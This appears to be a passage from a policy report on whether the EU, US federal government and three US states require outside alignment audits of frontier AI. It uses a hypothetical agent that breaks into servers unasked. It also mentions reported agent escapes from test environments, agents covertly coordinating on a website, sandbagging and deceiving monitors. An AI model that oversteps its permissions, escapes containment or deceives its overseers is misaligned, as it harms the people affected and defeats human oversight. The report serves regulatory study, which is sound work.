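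According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes.

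An appendix lists sources of risk that companies should consider. Some are capabilities, such as the ability to evade human oversight, and others are propensities, or tendencies. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, highlights misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance, lawlessness and discriminatory bias. The appendix also lists a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems.

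Lawlessness fits Larkmoor's case best. The Code uses the word for a model that acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have. An employee who broke into a server to finish a repair job would commit a crime in most countries, so an agent that does the same unasked shows this propensity.

Under the Code, evaluations must also draw out the model's real behaviour and minimise the risk that it deceives the testers, for instance by sandbagging. Signatories must assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances are things like the tools it can access). Because of the "and/or", a company could argue that it need not test whether its model would try to escape control, since the model is too weak to succeed. That argument would be hard to make for a model of Larkmoor's size after the summer of 2026, when agents broke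 out of their test environments and into real companies.

### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

Larkmoor would first write a safety framework, within four weeks of its notification. In it, Larkmoor would define its own levels of risk and the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The Code requires these thresholds to be measurable and to refer to capabilities, but lets the company decide whether to include propensities. Larkmoor could therefore limit how well its agent can hack without limiting how often it hacks unasked.

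The company then assesses the risks, adds safeguards, and repeats the process until every risk is acceptable by its own criteria. If it can't meet them, it must not release the model. An employee or a regulator could hold Larkmoor to this commitment, but Larkmoor still decides whether to release the model.

The results go into a model report for the AI Office. The report must give the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company intends the model to behave, including which principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These last two items would be the most useful to an alignment auditor, who could compare what the developer wanted with what the model did. Five samples would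 probably miss misbehavior that occurs in 3 runs out of 200, but the AI Office can ask for more.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. For Larkmoor, that is 22 March, when European customers could already have been using the agent for three weeks. In either case, the company doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the public gets at most a summary.

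### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must test the model themselves and have independent external evaluators test it. The evaluators need expertise in the risk at issue and experience testing models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect the company's secrets.

A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. This suits a small update or a cheaper version of an existing product, but Larkmoor could hardly use it for its first frontier model. The second is when the company looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

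The second exception is more troubling. With so few qualified evaluators, an honest search could easily fail. A company could also offer terms so restrictive that a good evaluator would turn them down, and then report that its search had failed. Clear standards for evaluators would make such evasion harder. In a call for participants in a workshop on the subject, the European Commission said the AI Office was still developing requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications.

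The obligation continues after release, when signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model.

### Signing the Code or going without it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported at the end of July 2026 that Meta had not signed, and that "X" (the developer xAI) had signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for alignment.

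Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 55 either way. A company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and access, since the AI Office will know less about how they work.

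If Larkmoor does not sign the code of practice, it has no express duty to hire an outside evaluator. But it would have to persuade the AI Office that its internal testing was as good as an outside evaluation, which is difficult when nobody else has seen the tests. Signing is probably easier for a company with few lawyers in Brussels.

### The AI Office's powers

The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Six days before enforcement began, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine model developers still took effect on 2 August 2026.

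| Article | What the AI Office or the Commission may do | What it could mean for Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Hand over the records behind its model report |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with outside experts if it wishes | Give access through an interface or other technical means, including source code |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Take the agent off the European market |
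| 101 | Fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Pay up to about $60 million |

Article 92 comes closest to a state audit. The AI Office may use it when the documents it has received are not enough to judge whether a company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the panel has 60 independent experts. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing before it asks for access.

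Article 92 doesn't prescribe a particular test or set a schedule. The Commission is to set out how an evaluation proceeds, and how it selects and involves outside experts, in implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under a law. Larkmoor can't know in advance whether the AI Office will ever examine its model, or whether an examination would look at what the agent does unprompted.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, regards restricting market access as one of the Act's strongest tools. But he told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can avoid the restriction by claiming to have fixed the problem, or to have shut the model down and moved to another.

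Because Larkmoor sells an agent built on its own model, the AI Office has another way to investigate it. The Office alone supervises AI systems whose maker also made the underlying model, and when inspecting one it may interview people and visit premises, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A Larkmoor engineer who knew of a dropped test could also report it anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The public has no equivalent, because the general complaints tool excludes the model duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on someone else's model, however, can complain about those duties through a separate channel.

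The AI Office is small for these tasks. It employed around 125 people in October 2026, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gave an earlier count of 40 people working on safety. The Office's legal power also doesn't guarantee it access to models. The New Indian Express reports that US export control orders delayed the Union's testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months, and an EU official said this could happen again.

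### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a spokesman had confirmed the requests by the 26th. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another dealt with safety and security, and the Commission has not named the recipients.

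The second set bears on audits. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*, the Commission wanted evidence of how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give external evaluators, what they do about those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Within weeks of gaining its powers, the AI Office was therefore checking whether outside evaluation takes place and whether companies act on it. This was still a compliance check, since the Office did not have to run a model to do it.

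In September, the Commission confirmed that it was examining a report from OpenAI about agents that had used a German developers' website as a noticeboard for weeks. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) cites researchers who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, involving the software library RubyGems, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

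In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed that the AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's break-ins. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected European companies, and how each developer had since changed its risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The replies arrived on 24 November.

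On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no fine and no order to restrict or withdraw a model. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, has argued that information requests are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

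### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic raise the question of whether the Act covers testing before release, which matters for any audit at that stage. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. A Commission official replied that the AI Office won't police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and says the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

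The Commission also told Soares, more broadly, that a developer's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, complain of "legislative gaps" that leave Europeans unprotected while models are being developed.

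The two positions are easier to reconcile for Larkmoor than for a company that never releases its model. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. Once Larkmoor sells the agent in Europe, the AI Office can ask how it assessed those risks during training and penalise it if it did not. The AI Office's power to step in during training, before any sale or escape, is much less certain. If a court adopted Scannell's reading, companies in Europe would have a duty to test before release, but no one could enforce it until afterwards.

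### Industry's objections

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act. He had a point about outside evaluators, whom the Act leaves optional and the Code generally requires. But Meta was free not to sign. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu states that companies may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. This option is somewhat less attractive because the Commission has warned that non-signatories can expect more questions.

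Google signed the code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned of slower approvals and exposed trade secrets. The safety chapter should not slow approvals, since no one approves the model before release. The concern about trade secrets is stronger, because a model report describes a company's methods in some detail. Officials must keep such information confidential, and the company can remove sensitive material from anything it publishes, but the report could still be leaked or stolen from the AI Office, as it could from any auditor.

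The Trump administration objects that Europe uses its digital laws against American companies. Most frontier developers are American, so any rule for frontier models will mainly affect American companies. But the Article 51 threshold is set in FLOP and applies regardless of a developer's nationality, and Borak reports that the August requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

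### Whether this is a compulsory alignment audit

There is a good case that the EU requires alignment audits. Every developer above the threshold has to evaluate its model for systemic risk, which on the Commission's reading includes loss of control. Signatories to the Code have to consider misalignment, deception and lawlessness specifically, bring in outside evaluators, and give the results to a regulator that can demand access to the model and test it again. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the same regulator by other means. Unlike a voluntary pledge, these duties are backed by a fine of 3 per cent of turnover. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models even before release.

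The case against is that the AI Office may evaluate a model but doesn't have to. The Act also doesn't require companies to submit models for government review before launch, as Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports. Larkmoor sets its own thresholds and can leave tendencies out of them. The duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from a voluntary document and lapses if a search for them fails.

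The second case is stronger. The Union requires an evaluation that extends to alignment, but it does not require an alignment audit, because Larkmoor could comply with the Act without any outsider examining its agent's behaviour before 1 March. On the five levels of duty, the Act requires self-evaluation, and the Code requires an outside audit from most signatories with a new and more capable model. To make that audit compulsory for everyone, the Union would have to write the rule on external evaluators into Article 55 and require a company that cannot find an evaluator to wait or to accept one that the AI Office appoints.

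## The United States government: voluntary testing before release

The US federal government is in nearly the opposite position to the European Union. It has an established testing centre but no power to make companies use it. Federal law allows a developer to release a model without giving anyone outside the company access to it first. Congress has debated changing this since the summer of 2026. The November elections made a change more likely, but it is still unclear what that change would be.

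### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, works through agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 it renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The companies give CAISI access to models before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. The roughly 40 evaluations CAISI had done up to that point focused on skills that matter to national security. No law requires CAISI or the companies to publish the results.

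The centre's position is also weak. Congress has not formally authorised it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so a commerce secretary can rename it or redirect its work without asking anyone. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, published a draft law called the Great American AI Act. It would have established the centre in law and given it $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, for three years. Trahan and Obernolte later split the draft into 11 bills to get it through committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor.

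### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the leading role in testing to the intelligence and security agencies. It instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency to set up a procedure within 60 days. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted, and an earlier draft from May left out its secretary.

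The procedure has four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
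4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early and can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the rejected draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. The final order allows up to 30 days, so giving an agency a model for only a week would be consistent with the order. The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be weeks before the public launch.

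Because the benchmark is classified, Larkmoor can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. It would have to ask the government, which the order lets it do while the model is still in development. In the European Union, the criteria are public, and Larkmoor only has to count FLOP. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* draws the same contrast.

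Officials had finished the framework when the 60 days ended on 1 August, but they did not publish it. A company deciding whether to take part therefore has to get the terms from the government, and outsiders can't check whether a participating company follows them.

A final clause bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that stays out faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn clients of the law firm Skadden in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that it may still lose, for example, government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. A company that hopes to sell its agent to federal agencies could therefore have a strong reason to volunteer.

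The clause limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of US export controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. So Washington can take a frontier model off the market when it wants to. In this case it used trade law, and no published test result showed what Anthropic would have to fix.

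### What the benchmark leaves out

The order's benchmark is a capability evaluation. A high score would show that Larkmoor's agent is good at hacking, but not whether it would break into servers nobody had asked it to attack.

The benchmark also determines which models get further attention. If Larkmoor had built a model that was mediocre at hacking and lied to its users about what it had done, the NSA would have no reason to designate it, and the 30 days of access would never begin. Cooley observes that the order does not address the governance of AI outside cybersecurity.

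The agencies have slightly more scope to examine alignment during the access period. The order does not limit them to hacking tests once they have the model, and a tester who reads the full record of a cyber test may notice actions that nobody requested, as the British institute did in July. But the access is subject to agreed restrictions on use, so a developer could ask for terms that limit the agencies to cyber work. Because the framework is unpublished, it is impossible to know whether any company has done so.

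The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to enter computers illegally, and it explicitly mentions AI agents. This approach fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data much better than an engineer who asked for a repair and whose agent broke in on its own, because computer crime normally depends on what a person intended.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

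The White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses alignment more directly than the order does. The six companies that signed it promised to monitor the alignment of their models and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. No earlier federal document discussed here includes both commitments.

The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, and no common method for keeping it. One company could have an outside team read thousands of records of its agents at work, while another could send a consultancy a questionnaire. Both could say they had complied, and nobody could compare the results. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", acknowledging that it isn't legally binding.

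A task force is now responsible for following it up. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a body with four leaders under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and that group would be the natural place to agree on a common method. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department, is building a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

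The force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. CAISI already works on two of the report's three subjects, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The third, "model control and accountability", could cover what a model does unprompted.

The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen if a company ignored the warning. The 120-day review ends on 12 February 2027. As of early December 2026, the accord was still the government's only statement on alignment that companies had signed.

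### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed plan for a federal duty is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 and which is still a bill. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and classifies their developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

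Larkmoor is almost certainly large. If it has earned $2 billion in each of the last three years, it also passes the higher revenue test, but it would be very large only if it had also spent $10 billion on development, far more than it earned. Large and very large companies would face different kinds of audit.

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay a third party to check every year that it had. The auditor would have access to the developer's records, systems and staff. Neither company could have a financial stake in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Each breach could cost up to $1 million a day. This is a well-designed compliance audit, but the auditor would report whether Larkmoor kept to its own framework. That framework need only set thresholds for whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", and could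 leave out how the model tends to behave.

Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough and whether the company follows it, and would cover models that the company uses only internally. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The department could revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe.

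These verifiers would have to consider alignment to some extent, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user. It also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Either counts only if it risks causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that habitually enters forbidden servers might never pose a risk that large, so a verifier could reasonably focus on other risks.

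The standard for an acceptable model is also looser than it sounds, because the developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with a very useful model could therefore justify a larger risk of losing control of it.

The bill addresses models' tendencies most clearly in its rules on incidents. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, or a case in which a model deceived its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the website LessWrong, notes that most of the events on the list would count even if they hurt no one. That is valuable because companies can learn from failures that did no damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* also criticizes the bill for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events.

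Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count as an incident. Without this exception, companies would have to report to the federal government after every good alignment evaluation, and they might run fewer of them. But the exception also means that the most informative evidence about a model's tendencies reaches the public only through the report that developers must publish at release, which covers their assessments of catastrophic risk and can be redacted.

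The bill's timing does not meet the strict definition of an alignment audit, even for the largest companies. The verifier reports on a set schedule, and no company has to wait for a report before launching a model.

### Trahan's revisions and the rival drafts

The July bill would let the government issue emergency orders when a catastrophic risk is "imminent". *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, extends that term to cover a present or impending risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is near. Others wanted changes after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, hoped to add rules on containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to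 add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Trahan's revisions of 19 November respond to this kind of criticism. They would guarantee access for evaluators, have the government assign evaluators, and allow corrective orders. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

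Government assignment of verifiers may be the most important of these. Under the July text, a very large developer picks its own verifier from the licensed list and pays it, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. Corrective orders would matter more for a problem like Larkmoor's. If an evaluator found that the agent entered forbidden servers in 3 runs out of 200, that would not be an imminent catastrophe, but an official could reasonably order the company to fix it.

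Anthropic has written its own bill and shown it to lawmakers. It would have outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine each covered developer and its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, at the department's request, and only over an imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. One of the three permitted grounds is that the model might escape its developer's control. The bill derives from a framework that covers developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Larkmoor would be covered because its revenue exceeds the threshold.

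| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would require on alignment | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced in the House | Licensed verifiers review the largest developers' handling of catastrophic risk, including evasion of control | The government, by emergency order |
| Trahan's revisions | Not yet backed by her Republican co-author | The same, with assured access, assigned evaluators and audits of self-improvement | The government, with corrective orders as well |
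| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House | Nothing specific; reviewers look at dangerous capabilities | The NSA, unless it misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating privately | Periodic outside evaluation, including the risk of escape | A federal judge |

In November, three House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The outline has no legal wording, so it creates no test that Larkmoor could prepare for. The older Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, has the clearest focus on alignment of any of the proposals. Its evaluation programme would have to assess systems that might modify themselves to circumvent human control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, but the Senate has not debated the bill on the floor.

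### Whether a federal law should override the states

Much of the argument in Congress is about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have suspended state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. Its supporters wanted to spare companies what Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called a "patchwork of fifty different state laws". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

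Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so much state law. The sponsors then narrowed it, so that the July bill would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. The bill would still replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

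Trahan's November version would displace only state laws that are less strict. This is the best of the three arrangements for alignment audits, because companies would have a single national minimum and states could still require someone to examine what a model does unprompted. Larkmoor might have to satisfy several states at once, but it could do so with one thorough audit if the states accepted each other's reports.

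### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen members from both parties have since joined a new House caucus on AI safety.

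Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that has not passed when a Congress ends lapses and must be reintroduced. Trahan's party will control the House in the next Congress, so she has little reason to accept a weaker text in December than she could get in the spring.

But the new majority is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as the work of "negative forces". Any federal requirement in the next two years therefore needs Republican votes and probably his signature. Republicans who might help include Obernolte and the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, who has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the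 Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Democrats can investigate without compromising with the president, and they have promised several investigations. Their oversight agenda includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A hearing can force a company to discuss what its model did, though usually afterward.

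### Whether testing should be compulsory

Voluntary testing has given CAISI access to models from five leading developers without a court case or a fine. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since they get expert testing, some of it informed by secrets that no private firm could know. But the voluntary system works least well in the cases where people most want testing, because a company that has a launch date and fears a bad result can withhold the model from CAISI, offer a weaker version, or keep the finding to itself.

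Mandatory testing would not be enough if the testing agency were too small to finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed federal framework, considers a rule that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but let developers launch if CAISI missed its deadline. On $10 million a year, CAISI would often miss it, and companies would soon learn to wait for the deadline to pass. The American AI Security Act has the same weakness, although it relies on the much better-funded NSA.

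The institute also doubts that Congress needs to create a market of private assessors from scratch, since there are roughly five frontier labs and a government team could perhaps test their models faster and more independently. Fathom disagrees, arguing that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, whereas a law that fixes one method would soon be out of date. Both have a point, and the two approaches can coexist. Government testers could cover weapons and hacking, where secrecy is essential, while assigned private evaluators do the slow work of reading what agents did.

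Industry's main worry is delay. Thirty days is a long time in a race between companies, but short compared with the months a developer spends on training and its own tests. If the government gets access while the company is still testing, the company need not delay its launch.

A more serious objection is that a government with the power to block a model may use that power for other ends. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and four months later it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whatever the reasons were in June, a developer could easily fear that the next refusal would be a punishment. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind in its draft, which provides for a single judge and bars any other agency from acting. It seems fair to require court review of every order to halt a model in exchange for making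 testing compulsory.

No test can prove that a model lacks harmful tendencies, so a compulsory pass mark for alignment would be arbitrary and might falsely reassure people. Congress could instead require an investigation without setting a pass mark. Developers would have to admit an evaluator they did not choose and give it access to records of internal use, and the evaluator would have to send its findings to an official who can order repairs. Trahan's revisions are the closest proposal to this in Congress.

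### Larkmoor's position under federal law

If Larkmoor wants to cooperate, it can seek an agreement with CAISI and give it a version of the model without safeguards. It can also ask the government whether the NSA would designate the model. To give the agencies the full 30 days and still launch on 1 March 2027, Larkmoor would have to grant access by 30 January, or earlier if trusted partners are to have the model first. The Super Intelligence Force will finish its review on 12 February, and its recommendations could change what the government expects of companies at short notice.

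Neither CAISI nor the NSA would be testing mainly for whether the model breaks into a system without being asked. Larkmoor would have to propose that test itself or hire someone to run it. It could also make the same promises as the companies that signed the accord, and choose its own auditor and definition of alignment.

Larkmoor may instead do none of this, because federal law allows it to sell its agent without any testing. It may miss out on some federal contracts, and it would still be subject to export controls, which can stop a model for reasons unrelated to testing. None of the bills in Congress would require an audit of the company by March. The FRONTIER Act's audits would begin at least a year after it became law, so even if it were signed in December 2026, they would come too late for this release.

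## California, New York and Illinois: published safety frameworks and outside audits

Federal law lets Larkmoor release its agent without publishing anything about the agent's risks, but California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states along with the rest of the country. Congress could still override the state laws.

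### The developers California covers

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, so some models presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe fall outside the Californian law.

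Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Larkmoor easily meets both thresholds. A company with an equally large model but less revenue only has to publish basic facts at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

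The legislature expected these figures to become outdated, so from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which is difficult when only the developer knows how much computing power the model used.

### The framework and the release report

Larkmoor's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces the risks it finds, protects the model's weights, and uses third parties to assess risks. Larkmoor must also explain how it reviews all this before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The topic closest to alignment is catastrophic risk from internal use, which includes the risk that a model circumvents oversight. That risk depends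 on the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

The law requires Larkmoor only to describe its approach to each topic. It could write that it hires outside testers "where appropriate" and hire none. But once Larkmoor publishes its framework, the company must follow it and review it at least once a year. If Larkmoor materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a promise.

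A second document, the transparency report, is due no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Outside testing is optional, and no official has to read the report before release, so Larkmoor could truthfully report that no outsider had tested its agent and release it the same morning. It could also send the model to an outside evaluator months earlier without triggering the duty to report, because the law doesn't treat access for evaluation as a release.

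Larkmoor may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, for up to $1 million each time. Violations include a missing document, a misleading statement and a breach of the company's own framework. Larkmoor earns $1 million in revenue in less than five hours, so the fine by itself is a weak deterrent. A lawsuit over a broken safety promise could cost it more by damaging its reputation.

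The attorney general would first have to find out about the breach, so SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If Larkmoor promised in its framework to test for unprompted break-ins and then dropped the test, an engineer on the safety team could tell the attorney general. If Larkmoor then punished her, she could sue. If she showed that her report had contributed to the punishment, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

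### Where loss of control and deception come in

The law centers on "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act bill later copied this threshold. The harm must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

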